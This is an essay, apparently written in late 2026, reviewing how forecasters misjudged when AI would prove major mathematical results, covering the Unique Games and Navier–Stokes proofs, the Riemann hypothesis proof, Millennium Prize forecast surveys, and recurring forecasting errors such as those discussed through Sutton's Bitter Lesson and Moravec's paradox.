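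As a result, the usual estimate of the number of primes below x is off by at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes below x, and the new theorem puts the error at around 10²¹ or less, ignoring some smaller factors. The full hypothesis, which Levent Alpöge and Claude proved in November, lowers that bound to around 10¹². Tim Santens writes in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) that he had thought the 7/8 result was complete science fiction. OpenAI said the result didn't come from the standard procedure, so it probably cost far more than the average.

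Another of the papers shows that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers. Many had hoped to settle the case of fractions with a particular kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers among the fractions, but nobody could find one. The model's proof doesn't need such a formula. It is 62 pages long and relies on two other new results from the same release.

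In January Litt had considered whether mathematics was full of "low-hanging fruit", problems that nobody had solved only because few people had tried. If it was, he said, AI would bring a huge advance. He took the lack of interesting solutions up to then as mild evidence that it wasn't. Some of the October results may be low-hanging fruit, but many are not. Xiaolei Wu, who works on group theory, wrote in *Proofs and Prompts* that the release had settled almost all the major open problems in his field, problems that he and his colleagues had worked on. He had expected this to take about a year longer.

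### The Unique Games proof

One of the 372 problems had a research community working on it. A unique game is a puzzle with many unknowns, each of which can take one of k values. Each rule links two unknowns so that the value of either one fixes the value of the other, for example "x − y leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7". If all the rules can hold at once, the puzzle is easy to solve, because one can try each value for one unknown and use the rules to work out the others.

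In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes intractable once a few of the rules conflict. More exactly, he conjectured that for large enough k, it is NP-hard to tell a puzzle in which 99% of the rules can hold at once from one in which at most 1% can. If he is right, an efficient method for telling them apart would also solve a huge class of other problems that researchers believe to be hard.

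The conjecture matters because it would settle how good approximate answers can be. In Max Cut, for example, the task is to divide the members of a network into two groups with as many links as possible between the groups. The standard method always achieves at least about 88% of the best possible number. If Khot is right, guaranteeing anything better is NP-hard.

To prove this, one has to translate a problem already known to be hard into a unique game. It must be possible to satisfy nearly all the game's rules if the original problem has a solution, and hardly any if it doesn't. The translation usually stores each candidate value in a very repetitive code, so that comparing only two entries gives useful evidence about whether the whole encoding is genuine.

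In the best-known version, the long code, value number j becomes a table with an entry for every string of k zeros and ones, and the entry for each string is that string's jth digit. A noise test picks a random string, changes each digit with probability 1%, and checks whether the entries for the old and new strings agree. They agree 99% of the time for a genuine table, but only 57% of the time for a table that stores whether the first 100 digits contain an odd number of ones. The test has the form a unique game needs, because the first entry determines what the second should be. But nobody had managed a full proof of Khot's conjecture with the known codes.

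Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, quotes messages about the new proof from his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards the conjecture for years. She wrote that it uses a "completely new bizarre code with a noise test", built by a strange recursive construction. The code was neither the long code nor the shorter version researchers had developed from it. She still thought there might be a more natural proof. The release also contains proofs of the main consequences, including the one for Max Cut, that don't rely on the conjecture.

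In January Litt had said that a new technique with no precursor he could find in the literature would be a sign that AI could do high-quality research. Moshkovitz's description fits that well. This is one expert's first impression, from the night of the release, but few people know the existing codes better.

### Whether AI mainly finds counterexamples

Many of the best-known AI results of the spring and summer were refutations, including the unit distance result and Alpöge and Claude's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in July. A natural explanation was that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Refuting a statement about all objects of some kind takes only one object for which it fails, and a computer can often check a candidate quickly. On this explanation, AI would be a very good search tool, and people would be left to build the theories. According to The Next Web's *An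 AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem*, Timothy Gowers called the Jacobian result amazing but noted that a counterexample is not a grand theory.

Even for counterexamples, the word "search" can be misleading. Bartosz Naskręcki, another mathematician, told The Next Web that finding one like the Jacobian example takes insight. The unit distance arrangement is an infinite family of point sets, and proving that it works takes a lot of theory.

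The October results are better evidence because there are so many of them. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among the 372, or 21%. Of the ten results from August, at least six are general theorems, such as the sphere-packing limits.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, compared AI with people. The post ranks open problems by how often papers mention them and finds that 32 of the top 100 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026. The 34 years from 1992 to 2025 produced fewer than that in total, and the best single year had four. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up about a fifth of the AI results, compared with a quarter of what people had achieved over the previous decade. So AI found slightly fewer counterexamples, as a share of its results, than human mathematicians did.

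This doesn't settle how good AI is at each kind of task, because the share of counterexamples also depends on how many open conjectures are false, which nobody knows. And the two counts overlap, since djbinder's count includes the October release. But AI's share of counterexamples isn't far above the human share, as it would be if AI could do little except refute conjectures.

The early impression may have come from which problems were easiest to solve first. Mathematicians who believe a conjecture mostly try to prove it, so a false one can survive for decades because few people look for a counterexample. There is less reason to expect a model to favor proofs in this way.

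The scale of the change is as striking as the mix. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* studied notable conjectures on Wikipedia and estimated that half of them get resolved within about 100 years, though AI Impacts warns that various biases probably distort the figure. At that rate, a given conjecture has about a 0.35% chance of being resolved in any six months, so the expected number of resolutions among 100 conjectures is about a third of one. The actual number was about 90 times as high. A forecast based on the historical rate, which is often a sensible method, would have been too low by that factor.

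### What mathematicians say is still missing

In his February essay, Litt asked whether a model could come up with the notion of a scheme or a perfectoid space, which reorganised large parts of geometry and number theory. He admitted he wasn't sure he could do it himself. In January he had also named asking good questions, making conjectures and building theories. The October release gives little evidence on any of these, because people had already posed the problems. Nicholas Williams similarly wrote in *Proofs and Prompts* that mathematicians also have to work out which conjectures are good.

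Some of the October proofs show a kind of originality. The mathematician Roman Sauer has a favourite trick that replaces one sort of geometric space with a quite different object. He found that the model had used it in two problems that he thought "could not be farther apart", and he called the solutions deeply creative. A sceptic could object that the model had read his papers and applied a known trick in new places, though Sauer had begun by observing that mathematicians also have only a few tricks and keep reusing them.

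The most common complaint is that the papers are hard to read. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed an AI's help to get through it, and she said its citations were often irrelevant. Melissa Lee of Monash University described a senior colleague who tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and said that if it had come to him as a journal editor, "it would have gone straight into the bin" (quoted in theHigherGeometer, 2026). Henry Wilton said the quality varied a lot and objected that OpenAI hadn't explained how it chose the problems. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI promised better exposition and citations in future releases.

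Bad writing matters because other mathematicians can make little use of a proof that nobody understands. The day after the release, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs so far. He expected people to find many new uses for the ideas once they understood them. Bessis argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* that mathematicians have long given the credit to whoever proves a theorem first, although much of the hard work lies in making sense of existing results.

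The complaint also bears on the bet, which was about papers as good as those in the *Annals*. The October release contains theorems in number theory that are surely strong enough for the journal, and they were produced at a small fraction of the allowed cost. The papers are less certain to get past an editor, so a strict judge could say that AI had met the condition for the mathematics but not for the writing. Litt, however, had promised to favour Besiroglu in unclear cases and had already conceded.

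## The Millennium Prize Problems

Forecasts about the Millennium Prize Problems take longer to settle than Litt's bet, which he could concede as soon as he felt sure of losing. Many of them depend on the Clay Mathematics Institute accepting a solution, and the institute waits at least two years before considering one. Anyone making such a forecast had to predict both when AI would solve a problem and how long the institute would take to accept the solution.

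By 2003 Grigori Perelman had solved one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture. The other six were still open in the summer of 2025.

### What forecasters expected in 2025

The fullest record of forecasts comes from a monthly survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025). The panel has 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy, and 60 superforecasters answer the same questions. In late summer they gave the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a prize problem by three dates. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who helped write the panel's report, later published his own estimates.

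| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Mayland |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 3% to 20% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 80% |

The superforecasters' median for 2030 was 20.5%, and the experts' was 20.4%. Within each group people disagreed a great deal.

Unlike the earlier surveys of AI researchers, the panel collected written reasons, some of which concern the route. People who gave high probabilities mostly thought modest improvements on current language models would be enough, especially alongside human mathematicians and specialised tools such as Lean and AlphaProof. Many who gave low probabilities thought language models could never do it. Several called for entirely new designs, and some named neuro-symbolic systems. One mathematician wrote that the models could get new results by applying known techniques, but only ones that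 top mathematicians would find very easy. Another respondent doubted that reinforcement learning could take a model past human experts, because somebody has to supply problems with a usable reward.

A few people doubted that the problems could be solved more than they doubted AI's ability. One put the chance that any of the conjectures can be solved at no more than 60%. If others agreed, the median forecast of 60% for 2040 was already close to the highest figure they would have given.

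Crowds on forecasting websites gave similar numbers. In July 2025 the 173 traders on Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* put the chance at 31%. The 53 traders on Manifold's *In what year will artificial intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem?* gave an expected date of March 2034. On Metaculus, the user isinlor (2020) asked *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, and by late 2025 the 230 people who had answered put the chance at 38%. Other Metaculus users expected the next solution, by anyone, in September 2031. Their median date for the Riemann hypothesis was December 2059, though only 21 people had answered.

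The most optimistic dated forecast came from Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In January 2025 he said in an interview that the company was close to solving a prize problem and that people would see this "in the next year or year and a half". Press reports later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes and described a team of 20 that had worked on it for three years. In June 2025 the Clay Institute's president said that AI was very far from having anything serious to contribute on any of the problems. Panel members quoted both remarks when explaining their forecasts, though each member usually quoted the one that agreed with their own forecast.

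### How Mayland reached his numbers

Mayland explained his forecast in an interview, the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. He started by checking the wording for "almost legalistic" details that could decide the outcome. The panel's question resolves yes on credible reports from the Clay Institute that AI found a solution, or that people found one with substantial help from AI. Help counts as substantial if most of a group of five specialists agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

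He then read the prize rules. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Rules for the Millennium Prize Problems*, the institute considers a proposed solution only if all of these hold:

- a "Qualifying Outlet", which the rules define, has published it;
- at least two years have passed since then;
- mathematicians around the world generally accept it.

For the answer to be yes by the end of 2027, a solution would therefore have to be published by the end of 2025, a few months after the survey, and the institute would have to act as soon as the two years were up. The institute took seven years to act on Perelman's proof. Mayland put the chance at 2% and called the find "super satisfying" because it let him go almost to zero.

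Mayland next estimated a base rate, the frequency of past solutions. One solution in the 25 years since 2000 suggests about an 18% chance of another within five years. He rejected that calculation because the problems are much older than the prize. The Navier–Stokes equations date from 1822, and mathematicians stated the P versus NP problem in 1971. He guessed an average age of about 100 years. Seven problems of that age amount to 700 problem-years with one success, so the six open problems would have about a 4% chance over five years. A trader on Manifold's *Will at least one of the remaining Millenium Problems be solved* did a similar calculation with 500 problem-years. Six problems over seven years gave 6 × 7 / 500, or 8.4%, which the trader rounded up to 9%.

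All these rates measure how fast people solve the problems. They are useful for forecasting AI only if AI works at roughly the human pace, which is the point in dispute. Mayland seems to have seen this, because he used the base rate as a reason for caution, yet his forecast was still ten times higher.

He also said he didn't know whether AI's scores on mathematical benchmarks were a good guide. He thought the hardest level of FrontierMath was somewhat closer to a prize problem than the IMO was, but a prize problem takes deep thought over a very long time. He also kept in mind Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. His sense that the problems were extremely hard was based on how hard they are for people, so he tried not to let it lower his estimate too much.

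Hassabis's remark became the biggest single influence on the forecast. Mayland couldn't judge the mathematics himself, so he asked whether Hassabis was a serious person or exaggerating. He decided the remark deserved a lot of weight and was surprised that the rest of the panel hadn't given it more. For 2040, he also thought there was a good chance that AI would be extremely powerful in general by then.

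Finally, he considered why his forecast might be wrong. He might have believed too much hype or overestimated how hard the problems were for a machine. He thought the second mistake was more likely, because the labs were already using AI on the problems and AI wasn't going to get worse.

Hassabis was nearly right about the timing. His year and a half ended in July 2026, and an OpenAI system solved Navier–Stokes about two months later. Mayland's trust in him therefore proved justified, although the forecast was wrong about Google DeepMind.

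### How much of each forecast was about paperwork

The panel's question combines a forecast of what AI can do with a forecast of how the Clay Institute will behave. A rough calculation helps to separate them. Suppose the chance that AI solves a problem is the same every year, and call it h. Over T years the total chance P is

> P = 1 − (1 − h)^T, which gives h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/T).

In September 2025, someone who ignored the prize rules would take T as the full time to the deadline, instead of subtracting two years to account for them.

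| By the end of | Median expert | Yearly chance, ignoring the rules | Yearly chance, applying them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 4.5% | 30% |
| 2030 | 20% | 4.1% | 6.5% |
| 2040 | 60% | 5.8% | 6.7% |

The experts can't have believed the 30% figure, because it implies a 10% chance that AI would solve a prize problem and have the solution published in the four months to the end of 2025. Many of them must have made their 2027 forecasts without considering the two-year wait, although others cited it and gave forecasts close to zero. The rules matter less for the later deadlines, where the implied chance is between 4% and 7% a year with or without the wait.

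OpenAI announced its solution almost exactly one year after the survey, an event to which the median expert had implicitly given about one chance in 20. With the rules applied, Mayland's figures for 2030 and 2040 imply yearly chances of 14% and 11%, and the 31% on Manifold implies about 8%. These calculations make the crude assumption that the chance is the same every year. A forecaster who expected AI to keep improving would have given the first year a lower chance, which makes the miss larger. Nobody in this record was confident of the right answer, but Mayland was roughly twice as close as the panel, mostly because he listened to Hassabis.

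### The Navier–Stokes proof

The equations describe how the velocity u of a fluid changes:

> ∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f

The left side is the acceleration of a small piece of fluid. The right side contains the push from the pressure p, the smoothing effect of viscosity (ν measures how thick the fluid is) and any outside force f. A second equation keeps the fluid incompressible. The question is whether a motion that starts smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time. Mathematicians call this a singularity or blowup.

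The official Navier–Stokes problem has four versions, and proving any one of them solves it. Versions A and B are the claims that smooth fluid motion lasts forever without an outside force, in unbounded space and in a repeating pattern respectively. Versions C and D are the claims that the motion can break down in those same settings, with a smooth outside force allowed. OpenAI proved C and D.

The force must be smooth, since otherwise one could make a fluid blow up simply by pushing it infinitely hard. A toy equation for a single number y, dy/dt = y² + f, illustrates this. The function y = 2/(1 − t) becomes infinite at t = 1, but it requires the force f = −2/(1 − t)², which also becomes infinite. For y = 1/(1 − t), however, dy/dt and y² both equal 1/(1 − t)², so no force is needed. Similarly, one can write down a fluid motion that blows up and calculate the force it requires, but that force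 is almost always infinite. The difficulty is finding a motion in which the acceleration, pressure and viscosity terms all grow without limit yet cancel so exactly that the remaining force stays smooth. OpenAI's solution is a vortex that spirals inwards, getting thinner, longer and faster, while its total energy stays finite.

According to Scientific American, this idea came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who realised that the often-overlooked force term might be enough to break the equations. Around autumn 2025, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University took up their approach with Levent Alpöge, using language models. Progress was slow until 15 August 2026, when they obtained a blowup for the Euler equations, which are the Navier–Stokes equations without viscosity. Tao (2026) described this work in *Finite time blowup with smooth forcing term for the incompressible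 porous medium* the day before OpenAI's announcement.

OpenAI's effort was much shorter. On 1 September its researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two prize problems, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave different groups of agents different versions of each problem, so for Navier–Stokes some tried to prove that smooth motion lasts and others that it breaks down. They also set easier problems. On one of these, nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to find a blowup for the Euler equations with no outside force. That result persuaded the researchers to move agents from the other prize problems to Navier–Stokes and give them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches, then used the company's coding tool, Codex, to collect each group's best ideas and pass them to the others. The successful group had about 10,000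 agents and finished on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. A different model, GPT-6 Astra, then wrote and checked the Lean version.

By OpenAI's account, people chose the problem, allocated the computing power and relayed results, while the agents did the mathematics. The European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) put more weight on the human part and called the proof the output of mathematicians and AI models working together. The two descriptions are compatible. Nothing suggests that anyone at OpenAI supplied a step of the argument, but its researchers made the most important decision, which was to drop the other problems after seeing the Euler result.

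The run was expensive by the standards of AI mathematics. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars". Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents wrote on all the problems would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. The roughly 130 billion tokens spent on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, several times the prize money. A forecaster who considered only what one model could do in one attempt would have missed this route, because it depended on a company deciding to spend that much on a single question.

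### The dispute over credit

Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using the outside-force method. He found it suspicious that OpenAI's result used this method, since he knew of almost nobody else using it. Scientific American reports that OpenAI denied the allegations. The company says that its researchers and agents did not see the pair's work before it was public, and that it did not look up any user's data. It acknowledges that it can't rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but thinks this unlikely. It recognises the pair's priority on the Euler equations with a force.

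The public evidence doesn't settle this. OpenAI gave its agents all four versions of the problem, so some agents would have worked on the forced versions in any case. They could also have found the published papers of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa in the stored copy of the internet they had access to. But the rumour started the effort, and knowing that a problem has probably been solved is valuable in itself.

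The outcome of the dispute matters little for judging forecasts, though it matters more for those that require a machine to act alone. Buckmaster and Alpöge, working with several language models, were already well on the way to a solution without OpenAI. The panel's question allows substantial assistance, so their solution could have counted as well.

### The route people expected for fluids

Specialists had a different computational method in mind for this problem. On 8 September, Tao (2026) described the approach to blowup that he called more "mainstream". A researcher uses numerical simulation or a neural network to find a promising candidate for a motion that blows up. The network is not a language model and is trained only to satisfy the one set of equations as nearly as possible. Someone then has to prove that a true solution lies near the candidate. By coincidence, a team using such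 a network released a good candidate for the Euler equations that same week, but the proof was still missing and might take an enormous amount of work.

In June 2026, AI's prospects on this problem looked poor. Howlett (2026) reported in *The million-dollar race to ‘blow up’ math’s hardest equations* that new results challenged AI's promise on fluids and suggested "a more human path forward". Five days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) noted that the problem was still open but thought a mainly AI-generated solution increasingly realistic, and worried that it might spoil the problem as a source of further advances. Expert opinion therefore moved from doubt to expectation over one summer, about a year after the panel had answered.

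The mainstream strategy eventually succeeded. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. This is a stronger result than OpenAI's, because it also refutes the claim that unforced motion always stays smooth. Tao (2026) outlines the method in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. Buckmaster and Alpöge numerically built an approximate solution that repeats itself on smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close by. The same principle shows that 2 has a square root near 1.414. Since 1.414² is slightly less than 2 and 1.415² is slightly more, an exact root must lie between them.

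People and machines divided this work differently than they had at OpenAI. Two mathematicians directed the project for months and relied heavily on AI to generate the proof. The proof has a Lean version, and Tao judged the paper readable in principle, with a clear overall strategy, though it still needed proper writing up. With Matei Coiculescu, the pair also released a human-readable proof for the Euler equations, again with a Lean version. Forecasters who expected numerical methods to solve the problem were right about the mathematics of this proof, but they had less reason to expect that language models would do so much of the rest.

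### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge also announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that day. In August nobody outside Anthropic seemed to think one was near. Anthropic had asked an unreleased Claude model to prove the hypothesis, and the model failed but improved a known result on a related question. Claude offered to write the work up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it. Alpöge and a colleague, Ralph Furman, then did so. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said that the hypothesis was no closer to being solved than a week earlier. The article described the result accurately, but it would have badly misled a reader who took it as a forecast, since the proof arrived three months later.

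The theorem Alpöge released covers both the prize problem and the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions. These functions control how evenly primes fall into classes, such as those ending in 1, 3, 7 or 9.

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the argument came from Alpöge and how much from the model. In his announcement, quoted in Harrison Dupré (2026), *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*, Alpöge said he discovered the proof "working with Claude". He put its length at more than 250,000 pages, which no person could have written by hand, so the model must have produced nearly all of the text, though not necessarily the main ideas. Tao described the proof as one that Alpöge generated using an internal AI model, but he also called Alpöge its human author, whom mathematicians could ask for help in understanding it.

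Formal checking played a larger part here than in any earlier result. OpenAI published a readable proof of Navier–Stokes along with the Lean version, so specialists could compare the two. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis was available only as Lean code, so confidence in it depended on programs that could check it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded that all 175,187 files had compiled without error by late afternoon on the day of the announcement, and that an independently written checker accepted the whole proof in under 28 minutes. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own checks and reached the same result the next day. Both used Claude to run the checks, but the programs that verified the proof were ordinary software that anyone can run again.

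By the next day, the Lean community blog reported full confidence in the proof. The volunteers had run the checks on an inert copy, so any malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Understanding the proof is taking longer. Tao's very early impression was that it uses the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, which links number theory to other fields. On 22 November, Rubinstein posted a 265-page working guide, written with three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen statements in classical language but doesn't prove any of them outright. A shorter Lean proof followed on 25 November.

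The panel's optimists had pictured something different. One of them had compared the Riemann hypothesis to the four-colour theorem, which Appel and Haken proved by having a computer work through a long list of cases. The Lean file is also long, but if Tao's impression is right, its length comes from formalizing deep theory rather than from checking cases.

### Which forecasts have resolved

Only one of the questions with written rules, a short-term one on Manifold, has clearly resolved. *Will an AI System Solve One of the Remaining Millennium Prize Problems* had a deadline of June 2025 and resolved no. The table shows the status of the others.

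| Question | Forecast in 2025 | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues: AI solves or assists, by 2027 | Experts 10%, Mayland 2% | Open, almost certainly no |
| The same, by 2030 | Experts 20%, Mayland 40% | Open, uncertain because of the prize rules |
| The same, by 2040 | Experts 60%, Mayland 80% | Open, very probably yes |
| Manifold: AI solves a problem before 2030 | 31% | Depends on formal acceptance of a proof |
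| isinlor: AI solves the next problem | 38% | Due to resolve by the end of 2034 |

Whether the 2030 deadline is met now depends only on paperwork. A solution has to appear in a qualifying outlet by the end of 2028 for the two years to pass in time, and then the Clay Institute has to act quickly. If it took as long as it did with Perelman, a paper published at the end of 2026 would lead to a prize in about 2033. OpenAI has said it doesn't intend to claim the money, but that shouldn't stop the institute from reporting that the problem is solved. The Riemann proof may have more trouble with the rules, because nobody has yet written the argument in a form that people can referee and a journal can publish.

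Other questions depend on how much the AI did alone. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) requires both an independent AI and a paper in a peer-reviewed journal. When 17 people had answered, their median was December 2035, and they gave a 26.5% chance of a date before 2030. By late 2025 the question had 20 forecasters and a median of June 2035. Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem* is stricter still, since people may build and train the AI but may not provide any part of the solution. OpenAI's researchers passed ideas between groups of agents, which a strict judge could call help even though the ideas came from the agents. The Riemann proof would probably fail both tests, because a mathematician worked on it throughout.

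Forecasts without such rules are easier to judge. Litt's ten-year prediction and the 2050 date from the 2023 survey of AI researchers were both far too pessimistic, and the Metaculus median for the Riemann hypothesis was 33 years too late.

The panel may still score better than Mayland, although he was closer to the truth about what AI could do. Forecasting tournaments commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, so a lower score is better. If the Clay Institute has not acted by the end of 2030, Mayland's 40% will score 0.16 and the panel's 20% will score 0.04. If it has acted, he will score 0.36 and the panel 0.64.

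## Which errors recur across the cases

The superforecaster Dan Mayland started from how rarely people had solved a prize problem. Daniel Litt listed skills that language models lacked, and Timothy Gowers studied how mathematicians find proofs. All three expected AI to take longer than it did. The table compares eight forecasts, or groups of forecasts, on six errors that could lead to such a miss. "Yes" means the forecasters' own words or rules show the error. "Partly" means only some of the forecasters made the error or the evidence is indirect, and a question mark means nobody recorded their reasons.

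| Forecast | Expected a purpose-built system | Judged by what people find hard | Required every human skill | Trusted a short or flat record | Ignored rising money and effort | Took criteria for capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell, 1958 | Yes | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| Gowers, 2000 and 2017 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| AI researchers, 2016 to 2023 | ? | Partly | ? | ? | No | Partly |
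| MATH scores, 2021 | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Formal proof, 2019 to 2025 | Yes | No | No | No | Partly | Yes |
| IMO gold, 2021 to 2025 | Yes | No | Partly | Yes | No | Partly |
| Litt's bet, 2025 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Millennium problems, 2025 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Trusting a short or flat record is the most common error, with five clear cases. No error appears in every row.

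### Expecting a system built for mathematics

Simon, Newell and Gowers all imagined a machine programmed with the methods of mathematicians. Around 2020, Szegedy and the organisers of the IMO Grand Challenge pictured a formal prover, and in 2022 readers of Christiano's post on the IMO pictured separate solvers for inequalities, geometry and equations in whole numbers. General-purpose language models reached research mathematics before any of these.

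In the MATH forecast, Hendrycks and colleagues were considering general-purpose language models from the start, and their mistake was about what would improve them. Litt's doubts were also about language models, so neither case is an example of expecting a purpose-built system instead. Such a system was also reasonable to expect, because AlphaProof came within a point of IMO gold a year before any language model reached gold.

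In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argues that AI researchers have made this kind of mistake for 70 years. The cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers plan as if the amount available to them were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be almost the only way to improve a program. Adding that knowledge helps at first and is satisfying. Then progress levels off, much more computation becomes available, and a general method that can use it performs better.

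This is easy to miss. Suppose hand-built knowledge makes a program as good as a general method with 100 times the computing power, but the program doesn't improve with more computing power. If the computing power a lab can afford grows fourfold a year, the general method catches up after about 3.3 years. A comparison in the first year would still show the hand-built program far ahead.

Sutton's cases are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Most computer-chess researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, and when Deep Blue won in 1997 they objected that brute-force search wasn't how people played. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, statistical methods beat programs that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

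The argument in Sutton's essay fits both Simon and Newell's programs and Gowers's Cambridge project. Gowers still thinks that working out how people find proofs is valuable in itself, but it is no longer needed to build a prover. His group couldn't have learned from the essay how soon that would happen, because Sutton gave no timing more specific than "in the long run."

"The Bitter Lesson" is a much worse guide to whether formal provers or language models would do better at mathematics. Sutton names search and learning as the two methods that seem to keep improving with more computation, and AlphaProof combined both. Someone applying the essay in 2019 would have had good reason to back Szegedy's prover over a language model. Sutton also wanted agents that "discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered", whereas a language model is first trained on an enormous amount of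 what people have discovered.

The chess comparison came up again in 2026, when De Toffoli and Duede's *After Math* quoted Tristan Buckmaster calling the Navier–Stokes result "a Deep Blue–Kasparov moment". That may be a fair description of the shock to mathematicians, but Deep Blue could only play chess. Sutton still counts it as a win for a general *method*, because search works on many problems, but that doesn't settle whether a single general-purpose *system* will do many jobs. The Bitter Lesson can explain why hand-written rules lost, but not why a dedicated prover lost to a general-purpose model.

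One test of the lesson is how much mathematics-specific work remained in the systems that succeeded. Early on there was a lot, such as the mathematical text that raised Minerva's score on MATH and the curated data that OpenAI and Google used before the 2025 IMO. People supplied this material for the systems to learn from, but nobody wrote rules for finding proofs, which is the practice Sutton warns against. The specialisation may have shrunk since then, as Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI got its ten results of August 2026 from an early version of its next major model. The labs haven't disclosed how much of such a model's training is mathematical, so this evidence is incomplete.

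Lean is harder to reconcile with Sutton's essay. People wrote Lean's kernel by hand and spent years on the definitions in Mathlib, and both have become more important as AI has improved. But Lean is outside the model. In the Navier–Stokes work, it checked an argument that the agents already had. If labs also use Lean to reward correct proofs during training, it helps models turn computation into skill, which is what Sutton recommends. A defender of the essay can therefore fit it to almost any outcome, including a win for AlphaProof, so the essay is weak evidence about which route to expect.

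The best methods of 2026 still came partly from people. Aaronson (2026) notes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* that both sides of the Navier–Stokes dispute agree the work built on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's approach. The agents could use that approach without anyone programming it in, because it was in the literature.

### Judging by what people find hard

Aaronson recalls that even his most sceptical computer science colleagues would have agreed twenty years ago that the time to panic about AI was when it solved the Millennium Prize Problems, and that many warning signs would come first. Presumably they expected those problems to fall so late because people find them so hard. Aaronson now says that he was wrong about AI and will keep asking himself why. He still unloads the dishwasher, but he doesn't expect anyone to need him to prove a theorem again.

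Litt made a similar assumption when he measured research by how many months it takes a person. The AI researchers surveyed in 2023 may have done so too, since they expected machines to be able to wire a house ten years before they could solve a long-standing open problem.

The IMO forecasts don't fit the pattern of assuming that problems hard for people are also hard for machines, because Christiano and his readers discussed at length problems that are hard for contestants but easy for a program. Human difficulty was also a good guide to the 2025 contest, where the language models failed only on the hardest problem. According to *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), several AI systems scored a perfect 42 the next year.

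Moravec's paradox is the usual explanation of why a task's difficulty for humans is a misleading guide to its difficulty for machines. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers play checkers like an adult, and difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He thought evolution had spent hundreds of millions of years perfecting perception and movement, while abstract thought was a recent trick that people hadn't yet mastered.

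Erdil (2024), then a researcher at Epoch AI, turned this into a forecast in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*. Erdil argues that evolution can't have set the brain's connections one by one, because writing down all 100 trillion or so would take about 100 terabytes and the human genome holds around 400 megabytes. Evolution can only have improved the brain's general design and the way it learns, and it had the most time and pressure to do so for old skills that matter to survival.

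Erdil's rule is that the larger the gap between the best and the typical person after equal training, the sooner AI should manage the task. He explains that this is counterintuitive because we tend to judge a task's difficulty by how far the best people are ahead of ordinary ones, so mathematics looks hard and walking looks easy. But people differ little at skills that evolution has worked on heavily. Nobody's metabolism is ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, whereas one mathematician may well be ten times as productive as another.

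On that basis he expected AI to take over software engineering and the abstract parts of mathematics and science relatively early, and the work of plumbers, surgeons and car mechanics later. The only obstacle he saw for mathematics was a shortage of good data, and he thought labs could get round this by paying people to produce data or by generating it.

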